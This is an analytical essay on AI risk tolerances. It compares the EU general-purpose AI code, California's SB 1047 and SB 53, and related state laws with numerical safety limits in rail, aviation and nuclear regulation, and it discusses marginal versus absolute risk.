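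In the March draft, the chairs let a developer reuse earlier risk analysis for a "safely derived model". The original model had to have passed the code's assessment and be on the market with no known serious flaws. The new model had to come directly from it, for example through further training or compression. It could not score higher on tests of general ability by more than a negligible error, and the developer had to be unable to foresee any new way for it to cause harm.

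EU rail safety law has a similar principle. Under a 2013 regulation, a company that makes a significant change to the railway can show that a risk is acceptable by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a "reference system", or estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval, and have similar functions and operating conditions. If the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe.

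The final AI code's "safe reference models" and "similarly safe or safer models" strengthen its resemblance to the railway approach, but they don't show that the code borrowed from it. The chairs explained the March provision as a way to avoid duplicating work and did not mention railways. They also worried that a broad definition of similarity could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

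A comparison with an existing system is only as reliable as the evidence about that system. A railway signalling system used as a reference has an authority's approval and may have years of service behind it. An AI model can become a reference after a much shorter time on the market, and the company that built it may also have written the criteria it passed. If those criteria were too lenient, the mistake carries over to every model accepted by comparison. Similar scores on general tests also provide little assurance about a specific danger. A small amount of extra training on virology data could leave a model's general scores unchanged but make it much more useful to someone building a weapon.

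Under the July text, a developer whose model counts as similarly safe or safer doesn't have to give outside evaluators the free access that the code otherwise requires after release, or publish a summary of the model report. The developer does have to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

Rail law also shows that the EU can put numerical tolerances into legislation. Since 2015, the regulation has included a target of one failure per billion operating hours for technical functions whose failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths. Aviation uses the same target for a single failure condition. Rail engineers can apply it because they know what each function does and when it has failed. Both are much harder to define for a general-purpose model.

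### Signatories' criteria and enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

Signatories could keep much of their existing policies, because most of these used capability thresholds and the final rule calls for tiers based on capabilities. For example, Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons can serve as a tier under the code, but the company also has to justify how its tiers keep risks acceptable.

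METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the code, for companies that need a framework. Its headings cover how the developer decides whether risks are acceptable, similarly safe models, and when the developer expects to reach higher tiers. METR supplied example wording for some parts, left others blank, and warned that the template might not fully comply with the code. A template can make frameworks easier to compare, but companies that use the same one can still accept very different levels of risk.

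The existing policies are weakest where the code requires more than a list of capabilities. For instance, when assessors examined OpenAI's policy in 2025, OpenAI had not explicitly connected its definition of severe harm to its capability thresholds. Connecting them would help justify the claim that a given tier keeps the risk acceptable. Anthropic no longer has a fixed testing buffer. The code does not require a numerical safety margin, but Anthropic has to explain to the AI Office what margin it uses in place of the buffer.

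The public may not see these explanations. A signatory gives the AI Office its complete framework but publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may also remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore have given the AI Office a numerical limit on acceptable risk that does not appear in its public policy.

The Commission can check whether a company has measurable tiers, a safety margin and a reasoned justification for proceeding, but it will have more difficulty showing that the company accepts too much risk. A British nuclear inspector can compare an operator's estimate with published targets. The code contains no such targets, so the Commission would have to argue that the company's reasoning is inadequate or that its methods have fallen behind the state of the art. For established methods, the natural comparison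 is with other AI developers, since the code defines "best practice" as what they accept among themselves. If they all tolerate a similar level of risk, the Commission cannot tell from that comparison whether the level is too high.

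## Comparisons with other industries in California's frontier AI bills

Almost a year before the EU published its final code, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a large AI model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing a disaster. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Like the EU code, the bill set no maximum probability of disaster, but it defined how severe a disaster had to be to count. Legislators also debated comparisons with other industries publicly, in hearings and committee papers.

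### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training, the bill required the developer to protect the model against theft, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. An outside auditor would have reviewed the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

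The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
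- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The legislators did not define "mass casualties". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a June hearing that nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm. But the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had complained in April that $500 million was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The institute had a point, because a test can establish whether a model finds a flaw in a power grid's software but not what the resulting blackout would cost.

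The bill specified how severe a harm had to be but not how likely, so it defined only part of a risk threshold. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 50 annual chance of enabling one that does $400 million. The expected annual loss is $600,000 from the first model and $8 million from the second. Only the first model's attack would count as a critical harm, and the bill did not specify whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a harm was an unreasonable risk.

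The March 2024 draft of the bill also included a marginal-risk test, under which a harm counted only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a large model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could as easily have picked up a knife. The final text dropped this test and instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other large models did not count as alternative sources, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. The text also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially add to that software's ability to cause them. Finally, it excluded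 harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The legislature changed the developer's main duty several times in 2024.

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| March | "Reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had, or nearly had, a hazardous capability, or else adopt extra safeguards |
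| Early June | Give "reasonable assurance" of the same thing to qualify for an exemption |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Adopt a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk |
| August | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |

"Assurance" concerns the result, while "care" concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer that ran every test its competitors ran and still missed a danger might have taken reasonable care without ever having good grounds for assurance. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* describes the August wording as a relaxation and cites a TechCrunch report that many of the late changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. In his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047*, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that reasonable care is the default standard in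 common law and does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticises even the stricter wording as too lenient on companies. Nobody yet knows how to build highly reliable frontier AI, it argues, so a company should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the state's attorney general can prove that its safety plan failed to provide reasonable assurance. Wiener had rejected this kind of rule, called strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it acted reasonably.

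"Reasonable assurance" is also a central phrase in American reactor licensing. The NRC may grant an operating licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that running the plant will not endanger the public. Nobody involved with SB 1047 appears to have made this connection. The Senate Judiciary Committee described reasonableness as a common standard in tort law, and Sneha Revanur, whose youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, testified that the bill built on existing tort law. Neither of the two committee explanations of the wording mentions reactors. Financial auditing is at least as plausible a source, since the bill relied on auditors, who give "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement.

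The bill's design also counts against a nuclear origin. AI developers would have judged their own models, whereas a reactor operator has to satisfy the NRC before starting up. At the June hearing, Wiener said that people in the AI field had urged him to require a licence and that he had "politely said no" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024, transcript). The Assembly committee's staff stressed that the bill created no licensing regime.

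### How a court might have judged an unreasonable risk

Tort law offers a precedent from shipping, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Courts treat this test as a guide rather than a rule, but it gives some idea of what "unreasonable" could have meant.

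Chris Painter of METR told the June hearing that testing a model for the dangers in the bill took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars. Suppose another round of tests would cost a developer $3 million, and the only danger is a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the developer should pay for the tests if they would lower the probability of the attack by more than 0.6 percentage points (3 ÷ 500). For a $50 billion disaster, the threshold would be 0.006 percentage points. Under Britain's ALARP test with a disproportion factor of 10, both thresholds would be a tenth as large.

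Without mentioning Hand's formula, the legislature listed four considerations for courts: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies resembles the EU code's reliance on best practice, but American courts can find a whole industry careless. Hand did so in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners then supplied radios that could receive weather forecasts, and he ruled that they should have. A court could have reached the same conclusion about AI developers if they all tolerated too much risk, though probably only after a disaster.

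### The comparisons supporters made

In a statement in the Senate analysis, Wiener said his bill's duties were modeled on the best practices of leading AI developers. At the June hearing, he noted that companies had promised in South Korea a few weeks earlier to perform similar safety evaluations. The Senate staff traced the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI but gave no source for the $500 million figure.

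When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there was in waiting until the risks were better known, Wiener cited data privacy and social media, where he thought legislators had acted too late. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice-chair, used the same history to argue the opposite, wondering whether the internet would have advanced as far if California had regulated it as it now regulates technology. Both comparisons are about when to regulate, and neither helps decide how much risk to accept.

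Speakers at the hearing mentioned nuclear power only as a source of disasters. Ari Kagan, who spoke for Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, said opponents wanted to wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". The history of the NRC's safety goals supports his argument, since the agency adopted them only after Three Mile Island, but Kagan did not mention the goals or suggest a similar figure for AI. The Center for AI Safety, the third co-sponsor, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which indicates how serious it considered the danger but not what probability would be tolerable.

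The committees' background material has a weaker link to biosafety. The Senate staff cited the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for AI that researchers drew up in 2017 at a conference centre in California. The state legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Biologists had met at the same centre in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and their recommendations shaped NIH's first biosafety rules. The staff did not mention the 1975 meeting, and the passages they summarised concern values and research culture rather than containment.

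In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig made the supporters' best-known comparison in an open letter, complaining that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. The comparison is fair as a point about priorities, since inspectors check a shop's kitchen before anyone falls ill. It also supports a stricter law than SB 1047, the bill they were defending, because a California sandwich shop needs a health permit before it opens and the bill required no permit of any kind.

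### The comparisons opponents made

Opponents compared AI models with general-purpose tools. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, used the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a motor maker liable for every destructive use would have to close or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted legislators to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, similarly argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

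At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company called AI "math" and said the bill would restrict linear algebra. He worried that he would be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to choose a dry day to start a fire. He acknowledged that his own model was too small for the bill to cover. Even if it had been larger, the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere would probably have protected him, because anyone can look up a weather forecast.

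The comparison with motors is strongest for open models, whose developers can't control what other people do with the weights. It is weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can watch for misuse and cut off customers. A model could also help someone design a bomb, which a motor can't do. Governments already control some products with many legitimate uses before anyone misuses them, such as explosives, because a single misuse can kill many people. Whether a frontier model is more like a motor or an explosive depends on what it can do, which the bill required developers to test.

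In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic raised a different objection and offered to support the bill if he amended it. The company argued that AI safety was too immature a field for the state to enforce detailed standards before any harm had occurred. It wanted the law to deter catastrophes by holding companies responsible for those they caused, and to base the degree of responsibility partly on the quality of a company's safety plan.

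Anthropic's argument is relevant to comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. Regulators in those industries can refuse a design in advance partly because they know from decades of experience which designs fail. Without that experience, a regulator may enforce the wrong precautions. However, the threat of penalties after the event works poorly for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The final bill was a compromise. Legislators dropped a proposed state office that would have issued safety guidance. The largest penalties, up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first offence, applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers still had to write, publish and follow a protocol before anything went wrong.

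By late August, the bill had divided prominent Democrats and AI researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared the bill would hurt smaller developers, while Bengio and Hinton supported it.

### The veto and the search for evidence

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He named no other industry whose rules California should follow or avoid.

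Newsom was asking for evidence about AI itself, which another industry's risk tolerance can't provide. But evidence about how a technology will develop doesn't determine how much risk to accept. If analysts had agreed that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a critical harm, the governor would still have had to decide whether that was too high. Wiener replied in a press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

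Newsom then asked a group of academics, led by Li and two colleagues, to advise on rules for frontier models. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They recommended drawing on historical experience, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms, so that legislators would have grounds to act before an accident.

Its main historical cases were the internet, tobacco and the oil industry. The group concluded from the internet's history that early design choices are hard to reverse, which gives some support to Wiener's side of the earlier exchange. According to *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a summary from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, the group thought that drawing on many kinds of evidence would make it harder for an industry to misrepresent the data, as oil and tobacco companies had done. It therefore put most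 weight on disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* identifies the central idea as "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union.

Nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants, the usual sources of numerical tolerances, were not among these main cases. Tobacco and fossil fuels do most of their damage gradually, to very large numbers of people, and the main failure was that companies hid what they knew. That history is a good argument for making AI companies publish their test results, but it gave the group no example of a regulator setting in advance an acceptable frequency for sudden disasters.

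The group discussed thresholds mainly as a way to decide which models or companies a law should cover. Such thresholds determine who must report on a danger without setting how much danger is tolerable. The group compared thresholds based on a developer's size, the compute used in training, a model's performance on tests and its number of users. It found compute the most practical measure of cost but thought legislators should usually combine it with other measures. Loring, in *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, describes these thresholds as "adaptive" because legislators would have to revise them as the technology changed.

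The group also recommended mandatory reporting of "adverse events". The term comes from medicine, where manufacturers report injuries that a drug or device may have caused, before anyone has proved the cause. This was the group's clearest use of an established safety practice, and such reporting does not depend on a risk tolerance.

### SB 53

Wiener used the group's recommendations for his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but does not forbid the release of dangerous models.

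| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Related incidents | A series of cyberattacks could count together | Only a single incident |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| Main duty | Do not release the model | Publish a framework and follow it |

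The casualty figure clarified the definition, but the changes to the damage figure and the treatment of related incidents narrowed it. If a model helped criminals carry out twelve attacks on power companies, each causing $100 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total could have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the same attacks would not be a catastrophic risk if they were unconnected, because each caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

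Neither "foreseeable and material risk" nor "unreasonable risk" specifies a numerical probability. Each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and may use several tiers. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define the disasters developers should plan for, but set no limit on how likely those disasters may be.

Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and reduced the duties of developers with annual revenue below $500 million, according to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly privacy committee. The amendments kept developers' risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view. The state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries instead.

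### Where the figures in SB 53 came from

Neither figure in SB 53 has a documented source in another industry. The closest match for the 50-person figure is HSE's criterion for large accidents, which also starts at 50 people, but the resemblance is weak. HSE counts only deaths, whereas California includes serious injuries. HSE's criterion is a tolerance because it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year, and SB 53 has no such limit. Fifty is also a round number that a legislator could easily have chosen without a precedent.

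The figures don't appear to come from an official value of life either. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at about $13 million in 2023, which makes 50 deaths worth roughly $660 million. To reach $1 billion, each death would have to be valued at $20 million, and each serious injury at the same amount.

The history of New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, suggests that the thresholds were negotiated rather than calculated. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set them at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state later adopted California's threshold of 50 casualties but kept the damage figure. Halving only one of the two would be odd if both had come from a single estimate of tolerable harm.

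According to the news site The Paypers, the RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

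### What incident reports can supply

Over time, incident reports under these laws could provide some of the accident data that AI lacks. California's late amendments made this less likely. According to the Assembly committee, they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Aviation relies heavily on reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same weaknesses. NASA has collected these reports confidentially from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. An incident in which an AI developer stops a model just before it causes harm may be as informative as an accident, but under the narrower categories the state might never learn of it.

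## Whether tolerances from other industries transfer to AI

In the California debate, people compared AI with sandwich shops, electric motors and Chernobyl, but they did not propose that AI developers meet another industry's risk limit. Someone who wanted to make that case would need four premises:

1. The older industry's tolerance expresses a considered social judgment about how much risk is acceptable.
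2. An AI catastrophe is relevantly similar, both in the harm it does and in who bears the risk.
3. People can estimate AI risk well enough to compare it with a limit.
4. The benefits of AI do not justify a looser limit.

If all four premises are true, AI should meet the older limit or a stricter one. If the premise about estimation is false, the older limit may still be the right one, but nobody can check whether a developer has met it.

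### Whether the older limits express a social judgment

Engineering shaped some well-known limits more than public debate did. The aviation figure rests on an assumption that made certification workable, and the core-melt benchmark partly reflects what nuclear advisers thought anyone could demonstrate. Koessler and colleagues found that many other regulators seem to have copied existing figures. A critic can conclude that the numbers reflect what engineers could achieve or prove at the time, and so give an AI regulator little evidence of what the public will accept.

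A defender can answer that a society may endorse a limit after living with it. The FAA has kept its figure because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, and HSE revised its nuclear limits after a public inquiry had examined them. This is a good defence of the level of safety those industries achieve, which people can observe, but a weaker one of the design figures, since few passengers have heard of a failure condition. An AI regulator who relies on public acceptance should therefore start from older industries' accident rates rather than the targets in their engineering guidance.

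The value judgments behind a numerical limit can also be hard to see. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Two regulators who agree on every fact can therefore choose very different limits, and a drafter who copies a limit adopts the judgments behind it, probably without knowing what they were.

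Koessler and colleagues reply that AI companies already make these judgments every time they release a model. In their example, a company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If such a weapon would kill a million people, that increase amounts to 100 expected deaths. A published limit would at least let other people object to that figure.

### Whether the harm and its victims are similar

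Airline passengers choose to accept the risk of flying and get a journey in return. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not have chosen the risk, so they are more like people who live near a chemical plant. The stricter limits for imposed risks are therefore better precedents than those for airline passengers.

The possible scale of the harm also differs. Collman and colleagues point out that even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, whereas leaders of AI companies themselves talk about human extinction. The argument from precedent still holds, because it allows for a stricter limit, but the older figure can serve only as a ceiling on acceptable risk.

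Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the comparison. American and British nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their numerical targets, so those targets don't reflect how much deliberate harm society will accept, but AI companies' policies are largely about people who want to cause harm. One reply is that the victims lose as much either way. If Britain will not tolerate an industrial accident with 1,000 deaths more than once in 100,000 years, it has no obvious reason to tolerate an attack of the same size more often. However, an attacker shares the blame with the company whose product he used, and the older limits don't indicate how to divide it.

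A related objection, close to Andrew Ng's point about electric motors, is that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model and its supplier isn't responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues consider this concern valid but not decisive. The same difficulty arises in tort and criminal law, where causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable for it. Courts decide which harms people are liable for, and an AI regulator could similarly specify which effects count towards the limit. The case for including an effect is strongest when a single event could do enormous harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. Direct help that a model gives a terrorist with a pathogen would count, while job losses caused by thousands of employers adopting AI might not.

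The comparison is easiest when a model becomes part of a system that already has a limit. If a manufacturer used a language model to control an aircraft's flaps, the existing aviation rules would still apply to the flaps, so no analogy would be needed. Khlaaf and West want evaluators to concentrate on cases like this because they think safety has meaning only for a specific use in a specific setting. Their approach covers military and industrial uses well, but it provides no limit for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

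### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries joined this debate in February 2025, at the session on thresholds that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held in Paris. According to the OECD, which does not name the speakers, participants said AI could not easily have limits like those in nuclear power and aviation because frontier systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to estimate easily.

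Others at the session objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history partly supports them. American officials proposed a maximum accident frequency two years before the Reactor Safety Study supplied a way to estimate it. But even after the NRC had adopted its safety goals, it considered risk estimates too uncertain for licensing individual plants. The nuclear example is a good reason to start discussing a limit for AI before the estimates are reliable, but not to base release decisions on that limit straight away.

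In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or spacecraft might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. A language model's failures can also be harder to recognise than a stuck valve, for instance when it gives a wrong answer that looks right.

Probabilistic risk assessment depends on parts that fail often enough to measure, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that AI systems have no components that assessors can evaluate independently. A neural network's dangerous answer doesn't come from a faulty part with its own failure record.

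Analysts can still divide the events around the model into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for an attack, first estimating each step for attackers without a language model, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. It then estimates how much a model would change each step. This can work for cybercrime, which has a long history. It works less well for loss of control over AI, because there is no pre-AI baseline to measure.

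The quality of a risk estimate depends on the danger being estimated. Participants in Paris warned against applying one standard to every domain because cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks from autonomous AI are much newer. A regulator could reasonably set a numerical limit for cyberattacks years before setting one for loss of control.

Collman and colleagues support publishing even rough estimates, citing NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving persuasion out of its commitments in early 2025 on the grounds that it was too poorly understood. They think the company should have left it out only if it could argue that the risk was below a stated figure. OpenAI now partly follows this approach. In May 2026 it wrote that it estimates the probability and severity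 of harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control.

However, including unforeseen disasters makes a risk estimate harder to use. Suppose a company's listed scenarios add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and its experts put the chance of a disaster they haven't thought of at 1 in 1,000. The total is 11 in 10,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the experts' guess about the unknown. Reporting this total is more honest than reporting 1 in 10,000, but a regulator could hardly use it to approve or reject a model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk.

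A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. When a figure determines whether a model can go on sale, everyone who works on the estimate knows which answer the company wants, and the inputs are uncertain enough to allow it. Collman and colleagues argue that the incentive exists even without a limit, because an honest estimate could scare off investors and make politicians question whether the companies should operate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the companies' figures and perhaps make their own. Regulators could also test the outside experts a company hires by including false figures in the material they review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of this kind, in which a cybersecurity expert received twelve probabilities, three of them falsified along with the reasons for them.

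If nobody can produce a credible estimate of the risk, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A reactor operator who can't show that a plant is safe doesn't get a licence. If AI law worked this way, poor estimates would be a reason to withhold a model. AI companies currently need no such approval in most places, so in practice the lack of good estimates has been a reason not to set a limit.

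### Whether AI's benefits justify a looser limit

Koessler and colleagues accept that a more beneficial activity can justify a higher limit. A drug discovered with AI could save more people in a year than a power station does in its lifetime. If AI were held to a limit suited to power stations, the limit might then cause more deaths than it prevented.

The relevant benefit is usually smaller than the total, though, because a safeguard tends to delay AI's benefits rather than eliminate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year and that a safeguard delays this by three months, leading to 250,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. If the safeguard protects against an event that would kill all eight billion people, it saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay if it cuts the chance of that event by more than 1 in 32,000. If it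 protects against a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, even preventing the disaster with certainty would save fewer lives than are lost to the delay.

On these figures, large benefits are a good reason to accept more risk of moderate disasters but a poor reason to accept more risk of extinction. However, the calculation does not account for who gains and who loses, and British regulators would not ordinarily let it justify a risk above their upper limit.

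Collman and colleagues also want companies to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefit. They complain that Anthropic has never published a comparison of the two, although the company says its work makes the world safer.

Some advocates count a lead over China among the benefits. Khlaaf and West reply that the United States could lose that lead by lowering its standards, because unreliable models in military systems would cause mistakes and give enemies new ways to attack. Their reply concerns models used in defence and infrastructure, so it is weaker against someone who wants a lead in AI research itself.

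### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West complain more broadly that AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted the language of safety engineering without the limits that gave it meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". They say AI developers adopted these terms before society had decided how much risk from AI it would bear.

Safety engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings. Khlaaf and West object that in AI, "safety" often refers to whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. In computer security, a "red team" stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, while AI companies use the term for people who try to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and West argue that these changes in meaning could mislead officials who approve military systems. An official who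 reads that a model has a safety case may assume that someone has shown that it is safe for a particular use, as defence standards require.

Microsoft says in its framework that its safeguards reduce risk to "an acceptable level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company 10% on whether it had shown that its thresholds kept risk below its tolerance, because it had not supported the statement with a risk model in any domain.

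Some AI safety researchers make the same criticism. Collman and colleagues reviewed five company frameworks in 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers disaster the most likely result of building superintelligence. Khlaaf and West consider such "existential" risks speculative and a distraction from the failures of existing systems. The two groups agree that limits are missing but disagree about which dangers they should cover. This weakens Khlaaf and West's case against AI safety organisations as a group, since some of these organisations also want companies to state a limit.

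Other researchers answer that the traditional tools would not work unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that these cases become less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case that followed every engineering convention could still give false reassurance about a frontier model. Khlaaf and West could reply that a system nobody can assess is not ready for critical uses. That reply is persuasive for a weapons system, because the military can keep using what it has, but less so for a general chatbot, which never had to meet a defence standard.

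Changing the meaning of a term is not always deceptive. HSE acknowledged that its use of "tolerable" was new and explained what it meant. Wherever an AI company uses a term such as "safety case", it could avoid most of the confusion by specifying which use of the model the argument covers and what level of risk the argument is meant to show.

### Marginal risk and absolute limits

A risk limit from nuclear power or aviation applies no matter how badly other operators behave, but AI companies tend to estimate only the marginal risk that a model adds. This approach is often sensible for dangers that existed before AI. Koessler and colleagues prefer it for cyberattacks, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

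The dispute is mainly about using other AI models as the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with mature industries, which compare the risk remaining after safeguards with criteria fixed in advance. When an AI company compares its model with a competitor's, the standard changes whenever the competitor releases a new model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to such comparisons, some only implicitly.

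Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. By October 2024, it could consider doing so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but the company would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's position, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

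The companies reason that blocking a terrorist on one model achieves little if he can already get help from an equally capable model with no safeguards. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if he knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both together. The company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside, although it struggles to measure its own. The argument fails more clearly for accidents such as harmful medical advice, because more people get hurt when more people use unsafe models.

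Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can miss most of the total risk. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that attacks the concept, gives an example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system. Whoever succeeds first determines the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that the system kills everyone. The total risk is 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can truthfully say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points. Their three contributions add up to less than nine points, so about 80 points of the total risk appear in no company's estimate.

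An absolute limit would apply to the 89.3%. This is why Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The forum post similarly argues that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless.

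The companies' approach has partial precedents. One is the GAMAB principle, under which European transport regulators judge a new system against existing ones. A biosafety reviewer may also worry less about one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already hold. In both cases, however, a regulator oversees the baseline systems or laboratories, whereas an AI company can compare its model with one that no regulator has approved.

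Several researchers would keep marginal risk but restrict the baseline. Raman and colleagues reject a baseline that includes every available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also criticises baselines that include earlier AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies disclose whether their baseline includes modern AI and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. A baseline without AI makes it possible to add up the risk from successive models and compare the total with a limit.

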